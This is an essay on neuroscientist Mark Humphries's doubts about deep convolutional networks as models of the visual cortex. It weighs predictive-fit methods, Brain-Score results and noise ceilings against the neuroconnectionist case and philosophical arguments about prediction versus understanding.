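# Mark Humphries's skepticism about deep networks as models of the brain

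## How deep networks are compared with the visual brain

Mark Humphries holds the chair in computational neuroscience at the University of Nottingham. According to The Transmitter's profile *Mark Humphries*, his lab studies how groups of neurons jointly carry information that guides behavior, and he wrote the popular book *The Spike*. Deep networks are artificial neural networks with many layers of simple units and connection strengths set by training. Some of them predict the activity of the brain's neurons well. Neuroscientists disagree about whether that makes them models of how the brain works, and Humphries is one of the skeptics.

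### The ventral stream and the convolutional network

The comparison started with the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas that supports object recognition in people and monkeys. It begins in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and passes through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex, or IT. A V1 neuron responds to edges, typically at one angle and in one small patch of the visual field. A simple classifier can use the joint activity of many IT neurons to tell a chair from a face, even when the object has moved, turned or changed size. V4's responses are somewhere in between. Yamins (2025), in *Deep CNNs and the Ventral Visual stream*, a lecture for a Stanford course, gives latencies that rise from about 40 milliseconds at the early stages to about 100 at the far end of IT.

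A convolutional network is a deep network for images that applies the same small filters, each a grid of weights, across the whole picture. The network multiplies each filter against every patch of the image and sets negative results to zero, which produces a map of where that filter's pattern occurs. A pooling step keeps only the largest value in each neighborhood of the map, so a slight shift of the pattern has little effect. The next layer applies its own filters to the pooled maps, and later layers repeat the process. In a network for naming objects, the last layer has one unit per category.

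*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) traces much of this design to the physiology of Hubel and Wiesel, who found two main kinds of cell in the V1 of cats. Simple cells respond to a bar at a certain angle in a certain place. Complex cells respond to the same bar at several nearby places, probably because each one collects input from several simple cells. In 1980 Fukushima built the Neocognitron, a network that alternated layers modeled on the two kinds of cell, and modern convolutional networks descend from it. Their filters stand in for simple cells and their pooling for complex cells. Their maps keep the layout of the visual field, and their stack of layers imitates the sequence of visual areas in the brain.

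The training owes more to engineering. Programmers set the filter weights with backpropagation, a procedure that adjusts every connection to reduce the error on labeled examples. In 2012 AlexNet, an eight-layer network of this kind, far outperformed its rivals in ImageNet, a contest with over a million photographs and a thousand categories. Lindsay notes that computer vision researchers have since designed their networks for accuracy in such contests rather than for resemblance to biology.

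She also concludes that the borrowed features can't count as evidence that these networks model the visual system, since the designers put them there. Evidence has to come from matches that nobody engineered, and the main candidate is neural activity.

### From network units to neurons

The experimenter shows a monkey a few thousand pictures, each several times and for a fraction of a second at a time, and counts the spikes at every electrode. The experimenter then runs the same pictures through the network and records the activity of every unit in a chosen layer. This gives two tables with one row per picture. The columns are recording sites in the brain's table and units in the network's.

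No unit comes labeled as the counterpart of a given neuron, so the experimenter has to build a counterpart. The usual tool is linear regression. For each neuron it finds the weights that bring

predicted response = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ + b

as close as possible to the recorded response on a training set of pictures. Here z₁ to zₖ are the activities of the network's units for a picture, and b is a constant. The network itself stays fixed, and only this last step uses data from the animal.

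A layer can have more units than there are pictures, in which case plain regression could fit the training data perfectly, including the noise. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, guard against this with a penalty on large weights. They deliberately use a linear map in their main analysis because a more flexible map might predict better partly through its own flexibility, rather than because of the network's features.

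For the test, the experimenter keeps the weights fixed and uses the network's activity for new pictures to predict the neuron's responses, then correlates those predictions with the actual responses. Predictive fit means accuracy on these held-out pictures.

Scores also need to be corrected for noise, because a neuron shown the same picture twice does not fire the same number of spikes, and no model that receives only the picture can predict the difference. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given that variability. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) describe the usual approach, which treats each response as a signal that repeats exactly plus noise that doesn't, and uses the repeats to estimate how much of the variance is signal.

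If a model's predictions correlate at 0.6 with a neuron's responses, the model accounts for 0.36 (0.6 squared) of the variance in those responses. To estimate how much of the variance is noise, researchers split the repeats into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two averages across pictures. If that correlation is 0.56, a standard correction for each half having only half the data (twice the correlation, divided by one plus the correlation) gives a reliability of 0.72 for the full average. So 72 percent of the variance depends on the picture and 28 percent is noise. The model explains 0.36/0.72, or half, of the variance that any model could explain.

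The 0.72 is a limit on explained variance, so the corresponding limit on correlation is its square root, about 0.85. A raw correlation of 0.6 should therefore be divided by 0.85, which gives 0.71. Dividing it by 0.72 instead gives an inflated 0.83. Maier and colleagues credit van Bree and colleagues with showing that this confusion is common and can inflate scores. Maier and colleagues also find that existing methods underestimate the true ceiling in various settings, which makes models look closer to it than they are.

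### The 2014 study

By the early 2010s, fairly simple models described V1 tolerably well, but not V4 or IT. According to Yamins's lecture, fitting many-layered networks directly to recordings from those areas failed because there were never enough neural data to constrain so many parameters, so the networks overfitted. The alternative was a task-optimized network, which is first trained to perform a task such as naming objects and only then compared with brain data.

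Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques while the animals looked at 5,760 images. Each image showed a computer-rendered object from one of eight categories (animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables) on an unrelated natural background. The object's position, size and pose varied, often drastically. Each image was shown for 100 milliseconds, and the response was the spike rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it appeared.

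The team first generated thousands of small convolutional networks, one to three layers deep. About 2,000 came from random draws over 57 design parameters, about 2,000 from a search for good object categorization, and nearly 1,900 from a search for good prediction of IT. Networks that categorized better also predicted IT better, with a correlation of 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those from the categorization search. People took notice, I suspect rightly, because the best categorizers predicted IT as well as the networks chosen for predicting IT, even though they were selected without any neural data.

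The team then built a larger, four-layer network and selected it using pictures of different objects from those in the test. It recognized the test objects about as accurately as a classifier reading the IT recordings did. Its top layer predicted 48.5 percent of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly double the figure for the best earlier model. The layer below the top predicted V4 best, at 51.7 percent. To check whether the network and IT agree only because both sort pictures into categories, the team also tested a hypothetical observer with perfect knowledge of every category label. This observer predicted IT clearly less well than the network did.

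That still left about half of the explainable variance at a typical site unexplained. The link between how well a network recognized objects and how well it fit neural responses mattered more for later work, because it suggested that progress in computer vision would also produce better models of the brain. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) say in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that newer networks have not borne this out.

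### Brain-Score and the scores of 2026

Labs that use different images and animals can't easily rank one another's models. Brain-Score is a public platform where researchers can upload a model and see how it performs on dozens of experimental datasets. It began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT, according to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score*, and MIT now develops it with EPFL, the Swiss institute where Schrimpf works. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) describes the results as a table with models as rows and metrics as columns, with the metrics grouped as neural, behavioral or engineering.

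Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, describe the calculation for one IT benchmark, which has 3,200 object images in ten groups and 168 macaque recording sites. The regression first compresses the network's units into 25 components, then learns from nine groups and predicts the tenth, with each group serving once as the test. The score is the correlation at the median site, averaged over the ten rounds and divided by a noise ceiling of 0.82. Huang and colleagues describe that ceiling as a correlation between two halves of the recorded trials, which by the arithmetic above is lower than the best correlation a perfect model could reach. A score of 0.7 here therefore does not mean 70 percent of the explainable variance, and it is not directly comparable to the 48.5 percent of 2014.

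The leaderboard's headline scores are averages over many benchmarks and are much lower. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) lists the scores of twelve older convolutional networks as of September 2025. ResNet-50, the best overall, had a neural score of 0.326, the mean of its scores for V1 (0.356), V2 (0.191), V4 (0.395) and IT (0.363). AlexNet had a neural score of 0.281. ResNet-101 had the highest behavioral score of the twelve, 0.44, but a neural score of 0.081.

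Huang and colleagues identify the 2026 leader on the neural leaderboard as a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, rather than a convolutional network. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and can combine information from distant patches in a single layer. On the IT benchmark, the seven architectures they compared all scored below 0.72 and within about 0.075 of one another. When they made small changes to the top model's weights that barely affected its outputs, its score varied from 0.618 to 0.719, a wider range than the gap between the best and worst architectures. On images and recording sites that weren't used in making those changes, the range was 0.039.

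Other datasets give higher figures. On their project page *scaling brain models* (2026), Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf report ceiling-corrected correlations of 0.80 for a large set of macaque recordings and 0.69 for human fMRI, which measures blood flow as a proxy for neural activity. A more elaborate map that pools data across subjects raises these to 0.85 and 0.72. If the ceilings are limits on correlation, squaring these values gives the share of explainable variance that the models account for, which is very roughly 64 to 72 percent in the macaques and about half in people. For one set of EEG recordings, made with electrodes on the scalp, the correlation is only about 0.25.

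More training images, more computing power and larger networks all improve the fit, but Gokce and colleagues found that the gains level off across more than 600 models and eight datasets. Architectures whose scores differ sharply after little training reach similar scores after much more. The largest gains came from giving the regression more neural recordings, which improves the mapping from network to brain without changing the network.

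The top scores are so close together that it is hard to use them to choose between theories. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports the same problem for human fMRI responses to video, where a standard comparison made diverse vision models look equivalent. Lindsay's review separates functional models, which only have to produce the right outputs for given inputs, from mechanistic models, whose components must also parallel the physical components of the system. In *Brain-Score* (2018), Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues make the stronger claim for their networks, calling them "mechanistic hypotheses" of the brain's own network. The regression shows that some weighted sum of a network's units rises and falls with a neuron's response to new pictures, but not whether the network produces that sum in anything like the way the brain produces the response.

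## Humphries on description, mechanism and biological detail

Humphries has written a lot about what it takes to understand a brain, but his essays for The Transmitter and his papers on neural activity don't discuss deep networks and vision at length. He may have come closer in April 2021 on Brain Inspired, a podcast about neuroscience and AI. The topics listed for the episode, *BI 102 Mark Humphries* (2021), include future explanations of the brain and whether details matter for AI, but the list doesn't give his answers. Readers therefore have to infer his doubts about vision networks from what he says about other models of neural data. A model can describe such data accurately without giving a mechanistic explanation, which accounts for a system's behavior by its actual parts, what they do and how they are organized.

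### Two ways to read a compressed recording

Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, examines dimension reduction, a technique that many neuroscientists use on large recordings. A recording of N neurons over T time-steps is a table with T rows and N columns. Dimension reduction keeps the T rows but replaces the N columns with a smaller number, d, each a pattern of activity that many neurons share. If five neurons rise and fall in combinations of two underlying patterns, two columns describe them about as well as five.

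Under what Humphries calls the weak principle, the technique is a convenience. The experimenter observes the brain only briefly, a few patterns happen to be enough to describe its activity in that time, and the compression makes the data readable. The strong principle is a claim about the brain itself, that the shared patterns are the signal a circuit computes with and the neurons are fragile, unreliable parts that carry it jointly. If that is true, a neuron that fires just before a mouse turns left contributes heavily to the path of population activity that means "left" but isn't itself tuned to left turns, and the field's long fixation on the tuning of single neurons is "misleading at best".

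Finding few dimensions would favor the strong principle, and finding many would favor the weak one. Humphries uses one data set to show that whether a count seems high or low depends on the analyst. Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 for an hour or more while the animals moved spontaneously, and found 128 shared components that accounted for about 86 percent of the population's variance. They called this high-dimensional. Humphries points out that 128 is about 1 percent of the possible 10,000, which could also count as low.

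He then argues that the true number of dimensions could be smaller or larger than 128. The method was linear, so it could only fit flat surfaces. A Pringle is a two-dimensional surface, but it takes up three flat dimensions because it curves. Neural activity may also lie on a curved surface, which makes 128 an upper limit. But the microscope took only two frames a second, so each time-step lasted 500 milliseconds, far longer than a spike. Neurons that seem to act together over half a second may not do so over a few milliseconds. Shorter time-steps generally raise the number of dimensions, so on this count 128 is a lower limit. He says choices like these let "us find the answer we want".

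Some of his evidence for the strong principle doesn't rely on counting. Sadtler and colleagues had monkeys steer a cursor with the activity of about 90 recorded units in motor cortex. Describing that activity took about ten dimensions on average. The experimenters then changed how the activity moved the cursor. The monkeys relearned the task faster and controlled the cursor better when the new mapping stayed within those dimensions than when it went outside them.

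Humphries argues that even recording every neuron in a brain indefinitely wouldn't show how it produces behavior without interventions. His best example is a leech study by Briggman and colleagues, who found neurons whose activity differed strongly depending on whether the nervous system was about to produce swimming or crawling. Raising or lowering the voltage of those neurons had no effect on which behavior followed. Manipulating another neuron, the one that contributed most to separating the two behaviors in the low-dimensional activity, did bias the outcome. Humphries cautions that interventions can also mislead, because they can disturb other parts of the brain. According to a reader's summary, Inverted Passion's *Notes from the book*, *The Spike* gives a simpler example in which a neuron from which researchers can decode whether an animal has just eaten may really be tracking the time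 of day.

The same distinction can be applied to vision networks, although Humphries doesn't do so. A weighted sum of network units may be a useful description of an IT neuron even if the ventral stream doesn't compute it. The analyst's choices matter here too, since the 2014 study counted spikes over a 100-millisecond window and a finer window would have been a harder test of the model. But the analogy is imperfect because dimension reduction gets its patterns from the neural data, whereas a task-optimized network gets its features from learning to recognize objects, before anyone compares it with a neuron. If those features then predict neurons' responses, that is better evidence that the network and the brain share something than a compression of the neural data could be.

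Humphries ends by accepting both principles. The neurons that track which way a fly is facing need only one dimension, a loop of headings, and motor systems often look low-dimensional too. His standard example of a high-dimensional system is the mammalian visual system, because the visual world is so varied. When Stringer and colleagues showed mice 2,800 natural images, the responses of about 10,000 V1 neurons weren't confined to any clearly defined subset of the possible dimensions, though some combinations of neurons were active together more than others. Humphries calls V1 "medium-dimensional".

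He then questions whether it makes sense to assign one principle to one area and the other to the next. He describes the brain as "one massive recurrent dynamical system", in which every circuit connects to others and activity loops back. It is "not a collection of discrete layers", though theories of how it converts between the two kinds of code treat it as a series of stages. A standard convolutional network is a collection of discrete layers, with activity passing one way. Humphries doesn't make that comparison, but it is close to what he does say.

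### Which neurons count as a population

He returned to the problem of dividing up the brain in *The challenge of defining a neural population*, a 2025 essay in The Transmitter. A city's population can be counted because people have agreed on the city's boundary, but neuroscientists usually call a set of neurons a population because they happened to record them together. The set might be perhaps a few tens of neurons with one kind of electrode, or up to a million with calcium imaging, which films neurons that glow when active. They then train a classifier on all the recorded neurons to study what the population encodes, or fit a recurrent network (one whose units feed back into each other) to study its dynamics.

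Humphries compares this to counting everyone visible on a city block from a helicopter. The instrument determines which neurons are included, and the model is fitted only to those neurons. A result about population coding may therefore depend on the scale of the measurement and have little to do with the scale at which the brain codes.

He doesn't think anatomy provides a better boundary. Neighboring areas of cortex differ in how densely their neurons are packed and in which genes they express, but synapses connect them in both directions. He would rather define the boundary by dynamics, treating two groups of neurons as separate populations if they influence each other only weakly. For instance, one group's activity might vary in many dimensions, only a few of which affect the other group. These boundaries would move. In slow-wave sleep, neurons across many millimeters of cortex oscillate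 together, so groups that were independent during waking no longer are. By the end of the essay he calls the neural population a "convenient fiction" that probably doesn't exist.

This argument is weaker than it might seem when applied to the ventral stream. The standard regression fits each neuron separately, so adding or removing other electrodes doesn't change the prediction for a given neuron. The choice of recording sites can still affect summary scores such as the 2014 one, which was a median over sites. Saying that a network's top layer corresponds to IT also assumes that IT is a unit with its own function. If IT's activity depends heavily on signals from other areas, researchers may have matched the layer to an arbitrary part of a larger system.

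### Prediction without understanding

In December 2024, The Transmitter published Humphries's *Imagining the ultimate systems neuroscience paper*, which describes a fictional future study that records every neuron in a person's brain from birth to death, along with everything the person sees, hears and does. The researchers train a deep network, which Humphries calls TraGeDy Net, on half of the lifespan. It has 1,000 layers and 2 trillion weights, and it is not a model of vision. It predicts the person's behavior in the other half from the neural activity, including chasing a hat in a gale, with an R² of 0.99, accounting for 99 percent of the variance. Supplementary figure 131, which no one will notice, shows that regularized regression reached an R² of 0.92.

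The essay is about publishing. Humphries complains that nobody could read such a paper, and he proposes releasing the data with a chatbot that can answer questions about it, such as whether the network did meaningfully better than the regression. Calling this his verdict on predictive fit would be a stretch, but the joke works best on readers who notice that the study has a near-perfect score and doesn't explain how the brain produced any of the behavior.

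He is more direct in The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, which probably dates from 2025. He writes that the past decade of AI has shown that our ability to predict "has far outstripped our ability to understand". One of his examples is face recognition, which is about as close as these essays come to commenting on vision networks.

Humphries takes his standard of understanding from the physicist David Deutsch, who says the details of a good explanation are hard to vary without changing its predictions. The Earth's tilt is a good explanation of the seasons because without it there would be neither seasons nor a reason for the two hemispheres to have opposite ones. Gods are a bad explanation because almost any other gods could be substituted without changing the predictions.

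Humphries doesn't apply this test to vision models, but it can be applied to the IT benchmark. The architectures that Huang and colleagues compared had nearly equal scores, so a network's design can vary a good deal without much effect on how well it predicts IT. By Deutsch's standard, the architecture doesn't explain much. Training might explain more, because in 2014 networks that were better at recognizing objects also predicted IT better, although this link is weaker among more recent networks.

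Humphries still sees prediction as a worthwhile goal. He doubts that anyone will fully understand the brain, because that would require knowledge about it to be finite, accessible and within our power to understand. Even if each of these had a probability of 0.79, the chance of all three would be just under a half. He would settle for predicting the effects of interventions well enough to repair a brain that goes wrong, which he calls "as good an ending as any". A network could be useful for this even if nobody understood why it worked.

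### Spikes, failures and silent neurons

A unit in a standard convolutional network outputs a number, and once the network is trained, that number is normally the same every time the network gets the same picture. Neurons send electrical pulses and are less consistent. In *The spike*, Humphries (2021) follows these pulses through the brain for 2.1 seconds, from the sight of a cookie to the hand reaching for it, and includes chapters on failure, dark neurons and spontaneity.

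A spike is all-or-nothing, so a neuron can't send a stronger one. According to Inverted Passion's notes on Humphries's book *The Spike*, a neuron connects to about 7,500 others on average, and it often takes hundreds of extra excitatory spikes arriving together to change its firing. The Neurocritic's *Overview of 'The Spike'* (2021) quotes the book's estimate of "thirty-four billion billion cortical spikes" in a lifetime. Humphries's 2024 essay gives the figure as 34 billion, which must be a slip, because the cortex has very roughly 20 billion neurons and each would then fire fewer than two spikes in a lifetime.

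Many spikes also fail at the synapse, the junction between one neuron and the next. A spike that reaches the end of a neuron's output fiber should release molecules that cross the synapse, but sometimes it releases none. According to Inverted Passion's notes, these random failures may keep the brain from overfitting, or learning the accidents of its experience along with the regularities. Engineers do something similar with dropout, used in AlexNet, which switches off random units while a network trains. Dropout can give deep networks a rough counterpart to synaptic failure during training, but it is usually off by the time anyone compares them with a brain.

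Dark neurons hardly ever fire. The notes give an average rate of about one spike per second, with most spikes coming from a small minority of neurons that fire more than ten times a second. If both figures are right, that minority can't be more than about a tenth of all neurons. In a talk description for the University of Nottingham, Humphries refers to "the billions that send no spikes at all", while the summary of his interview in Brain Science's *Understanding Action Potentials (spikes) with Mark Humphries (BS 186)* says only that they rarely fire. Silent neurons are hard to distinguish from rarely firing ones in practice, because a neuron that stays silent throughout an experiment might respond to something the experimenter never showed it. Nobody knows what dark neurons are for, but they may be extremely specialized or provide spare capacity for learning.

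Convolutional networks also have silent units, since any unit whose inputs sum to a negative number outputs zero. Sampling may be a bigger problem for the comparison, because electrodes tend to pick up active neurons. A high predictive fit may therefore apply mainly to the active minority.

Brains also produce activity without outside input, whereas a standard convolutional network does nothing until it is given an image. A neuron can fire spontaneously, and loops of connections can keep the activity going. According to the Brain Science summary, outside stimuli seem to account for only a minority of the brain's activity.

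Averaging over repeats removes some of this variability before a network is scored, and the noise ceiling corrects for the rest. In his 2020 paper Humphries says that such variability is noise "from the observer's point of view, not the brain's". The recordings from moving mice support him, because the spontaneous activity in V1 was highly structured and its main components stayed correlated with themselves for tens of seconds. A model that receives only the picture can't predict that activity, but because of the noise ceiling, this failure doesn't lower its score. A network could therefore reach the ceiling and still miss much of what V1 does, though Humphries doesn't draw this conclusion.

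### When missing detail matters

The 2020 paper also asks why neurons are so complicated. A survey of gene activity in mouse cortex found 117 classes of neuron. The dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's inputs, can compute enough for a single cell to work like a two-layer network. The recurrent networks that researchers fit to population activity have almost none of this detail. They use "a cartoon model of a neuron", which adds up its inputs and passes the sum through a fixed curve. They can still reproduce the low-dimensional activity of the cortex. With enough units, such networks can approximate a very wide range of dynamical systems.

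The units of a convolutional network simplify real neurons in the same crude way. Humphries doesn't conclude, even about recurrent networks, that such units make a network a bad model of the brain. He leaves open whether the variety of cell types is essential to the brain's dynamics or a by-product, and says that anyone who accepts the strong principle needs to explain why that variety exists. But reproducing the brain's activity is weak evidence about the parts, because parts quite unlike real neurons can reproduce it.

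Lindsay replies to the complaint about missing detail in a review. Every model leaves things out, so it has to be judged by its purpose. If the purpose is to predict an IT neuron's average spike count over a tenth of a second, leaving out individual spikes and failed transmissions matters very little. This reply helps Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues less, because they call their networks mechanistic hypotheses. By Lindsay's own definition of a mechanistic model, that claim requires saying which physical component a unit stands for, which could be a neuron, a stretch of dendrite or a group of a hundred cells.

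The answer affects which omissions are serious. If a unit stands for a group of cells, failures at single synapses may average out. Feedback from later visual areas doesn't, and a standard convolutional network has none. The lack of feedback therefore seems a stronger objection than the lack of spikes, but someone would still have to show that feedback changes the responses the model is meant to explain.

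Humphries leaves out plenty of detail in his own models. *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output* (Humphries, 2025) is about the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help control movement. He calls how they do their job "a less-asked but equally important question" compared with what the job is. He starts with the physical facts that their output regions have far fewer neurons than the areas they send signals to, and that they inhibit those areas continuously. His solution is quite abstract. Each output neuron sets the weight of a basis function, one of a set of simple curves that add up to a more complicated one, and the neuron's synaptic contacts determine the curve's shape.

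He also uses neural networks as models. World Wide's *Neuron Populations* advertises a doctoral project with Humphries and Stephen Coombes, due to start in October 2024, to test whether the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, works as a recurrent network with only inhibitory connections. The plan was to build and analyze such networks and use them to predict what the striatum computes and how its neurons behave.

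## The case for deep networks as models of the brain

Deep networks leave out most of the brain's biology, and their defenders don't deny it. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, argue that a model with every molecular detail might explain a brain no better than one person's brain explains another's. They are defending the approach in general rather than answering Humphries, but they suggest that researchers can find out which details matter by adding them to a network and checking whether it then matches the brain better.

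### The argument from optimization

A neuroscientist can describe what a neuron responds to, and even trace the circuit behind the response, without knowing why the brain has such a neuron. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, think deep networks can help explain why. Researchers train a network on something people do, such as recognizing objects, and check whether it develops properties found in the brain. If it does, and nobody built those properties in, the brain may also have them because of the demands of the task. Evolution and experience would have pushed the brain toward the same solution that training produced in the network. Kanwisher told The Transmitter that the similarity between networks and brains is astonishing because it "did not have to be" there.

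Doerig and colleagues call this normative modeling, and they want the network compared with others trained for different goals. One example is the face patches, areas of the macaque brain that respond to faces. A network trained to separate the independent factors behind its images predicted the activity of neurons there better than several networks without that goal. Doerig and colleagues infer that face patches serve the same goal. In another study, recurrent networks learned to turn a picture into a numerical summary of a sentence describing it. These networks explained activity in large parts of the human visual system better than networks trained to name objects, so naming objects may not be the best description of what the visual system is for.

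The inference depends on hard tasks having few good solutions. If there were many, a brain and a network could do the same task in unrelated ways. It also depends on the brain having its properties because they help it do the task. Some of those properties could instead exist because a brain has to limit its use of energy and wiring.

For the argument to hold, training also has to make a real difference, and the evidence that it does is too weak. *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* (Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield, 2020) reports that trained networks predicted fMRI responses only about 5 to 10 percent more accurately than untrained ones in most visual regions. The best object recognizers explained about 60 percent of the variance in IT neurons, but much worse recognizers explained only 5 percent less. If a network with random weights predicts brain responses almost as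 well as a trained one, its architecture explains most of that accuracy and the task explains only the rest.

An obvious objection to task-optimized networks used to be that no animal learns to see from a million labeled photographs. Doerig and colleagues answer it with networks that learn from unlabeled images, using tasks generated by the training procedure itself. These networks match neural data as well as networks trained on labels, or better. But if networks can become brain-like without learning to name anything, naming objects can't be the only goal that produces brain-like responses. A defender could say that both kinds of training serve some broader goal, such as representing the visual world usefully. That may well be true, but it is a vaguer explanation than the one Kanwisher and colleagues set out to find.

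### Changing one ingredient at a time

A network may have millions of weights, but Doerig and colleagues list only four things that the researcher sets by hand: the architecture, the training data, the objective (the quantity that training improves) and the learning rule (the procedure for changing the weights). Each can represent a hypothesis about the brain, which the researcher tests by training two networks that differ only in that ingredient and comparing both with experimental data. Doerig and colleagues see little value in reporting how much variance a single network explains. Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, likewise insist on control models, because even a model that only compares pixels explains a little of the activity in visual areas.

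Feedback, which standard convolutional networks lack, is the best-tested case. Researchers trained networks with and without recurrent connections using the same data, objective and learning rule. The recurrent networks better matched both the way human brain activity unfolds over time and people's reaction times. Saxe and colleagues add that recurrence improves the fit most for difficult images and for the later part of a neuron's response. The critics were right about feedback, but researchers had to compare networks to learn where it matters.

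Work on crowding went much the same way. People find an object harder to identify when other objects surround it, and the effect depends on the arrangement of the whole display. Psychologists attributed this dependence to "perceptual grouping", which Doerig and colleagues consider too imprecise to test easily. Convolutional networks failed to reproduce the dependence, but a network with an added recurrent stage that groups parts of the image succeeded across a range of displays. That network gave researchers a specific version of the grouping idea that they could run and test.

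Changing the training data has also been informative. Networks trained on unlabeled video can account for the division between the ventral visual stream and the dorsal stream, a second visual pathway. Training on low-resolution images improves the fit to mouse visual cortex, as one might expect, since mice have blurry vision. The learning rule is the weakest of the four. Nearly everyone uses backpropagation. Doerig and colleagues concede that its standard form is not biologically plausible, although several groups are working on versions that might be.

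Saxe and colleagues' more basic worry is that nobody has good principles for choosing what to vary. The number of possible networks is enormous, and a neuroscientist who tries one design after another to see what works is doing something very close to ordinary AI research. Doerig and colleagues partly agree. They say that fitting an off-the-shelf engineering network to brain data without a biological hypothesis falls outside their approach, a standard that would exclude a good deal of leaderboard work.

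### Judging a program by its record

Doerig and colleagues call their approach neuroconnectionism and say it should be judged as a research program, a term from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. In Lakatos's account, a program has a core of assumptions that its members hold fixed and a belt of more specific hypotheses that they test and replace. A failed prediction counts against the belt first. For example, when a planet strayed from the orbit Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. Lakatos held that scientists should give up the core only when it stops producing new predictions that turn out to be right.

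The core claims of neuroconnectionism are that brain science needs complex models whose behavior emerges from many simple units, and that artificial neural networks are a suitable language for writing such models because they are abstract enough to run at scale and close enough to biology to compare with neurons. Any particular network belongs to the belt, so AlexNet could turn out to be a terrible model of IT without refuting the program.

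Doerig and colleagues then review models of vision. HMAX, a descendant of the Neocognitron, matched people's ability to spot animals in brief glimpses but didn't match activity in IT. Convolutional networks trained on photographs did match IT, but they needed huge numbers of labels and couldn't reproduce the timing of neural responses. Training without labels dealt with the first problem, and adding recurrence dealt with the second. Other problems remain open, including adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's answer. Doerig and colleagues regard such failures as guides to further work rather than obstacles to it.

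This is a reasonable reply to anyone who dismisses the whole approach because one network fails one test. It is weaker as a positive argument, because most of the history above consists of repairs to known failures, and Lakatos asked for successful new predictions. Doerig and colleagues do have some. In one study, researchers used a network trained on object categories to map a space of possible objects, then used that map to predict what neurons in an uncharacterized part of IT would respond to most strongly. A few more results like that would help the case more than another round of repairs.

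The core is also very hard to refute. Doerig and colleagues point out that multilayer and recurrent networks can in principle implement even the symbolic systems that some critics say thought requires. If networks are a language that can express nearly any theory, the failure of one theory does little to discredit the language. Networks may still be a useful language for theories of the brain, but that is a more modest claim than calling a particular network a mechanistic hypothesis, as Brain-Score's creators did.

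### Using a network to control neurons

In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo of MIT used a network to make new images that should push chosen neurons in V4 into a chosen state, a harder task than predicting responses to more photographs. To do this, according to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they started with a network trained to recognize objects in more than a million labeled images. They showed the same pictures to the network and to animals, and used the responses to match V4 neurons with nodes in the network, 5 to 40 neurons at a time.

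This is possible because a network's response changes smoothly with its input. A computer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect a unit, make the changes that help, and repeat. Storrs and Kriegeskorte describe images made this way, starting from visual noise.

In one test, the team made images meant to drive a single neuron as hard as possible. The images didn't look like natural objects, but on average they made the neurons about 40 percent more active than natural images did. In a harder test, the team tried to excite one neuron while keeping its neighbors quiet. For most of the neurons they tried, they raised the target's activity with little increase in the others.

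Controlling neurons' activity is a harder test for a network than predicting it. Held-out photographs resemble the photographs used for fitting, so a network can predict well by relying on features that merely accompany the ones that drive the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to curved outlines, but the network relies on fur because furry things in the photographs tend to have curved outlines. The network would still predict responses to new photographs well, but an image designed to excite the neuron would be full of fur, and the neuron would barely respond. The network's images did excite the neurons, so it had picked up something that drives them.

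The network's predictions were nearly 90 percent accurate for natural images but about 54 percent for the synthetic ones. Bashivan said a good model should ideally predict accurately whatever the input.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how V4 works. The team changed the picture but did not interfere with the processing between the eye and V4. Any other model that made the same predictions would have produced equally good images, whatever its parts. The team did not test what the neurons contribute to recognition. By contrast, in the leech study that Humphries admires, the experimenters manipulated the neurons themselves and watched what the animal did.

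DiCarlo told MIT News that "whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful", and the team hoped that similar methods might one day help treat depression. Humphries would presumably have little objection to that goal, though he doesn't call this kind of usefulness understanding.

### Does better prediction cost understanding?

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta doesn't call it understanding either. In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2020), she criticizes Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo for suggesting that understanding could mean the ability to predict and control. She adopts the philosopher Henk de Regt's test, by which scientists find a theory intelligible if they can tell roughly what it predicts without doing the exact calculation.

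Early models of visual neurons are easy to understand. They add up the light falling on the excitatory and inhibitory parts of a neuron's patch of the visual field and convert the sum into a firing rate, so more light on the excitatory part means more spikes. These models do fairly well with dots and bars but badly with photographs. Later models added inhibition between neurons with different preferences, but still did poorly with natural images. Convolutional networks did much better. One learned to predict the responses of cells in the retina from 25 minutes of moving images, and even a version trained only on flickering noise made fairly good predictions for natural scenes. But nobody can tell from the network's weights how a given change in the scene will affect the predicted response.

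Chirimuuta thinks this pattern will last because predicting neurons under natural conditions takes a complicated nonlinear function, and people can't anticipate what such a function will do, as they must to understand it. Better tools for analyzing networks might eventually let someone write the function down, but it would have so many terms that reading it would reveal little about how the neuron behaves. She accepts that the simple models are false, but thinks people often rely on useful falsehoods to understand things too complicated to grasp whole.

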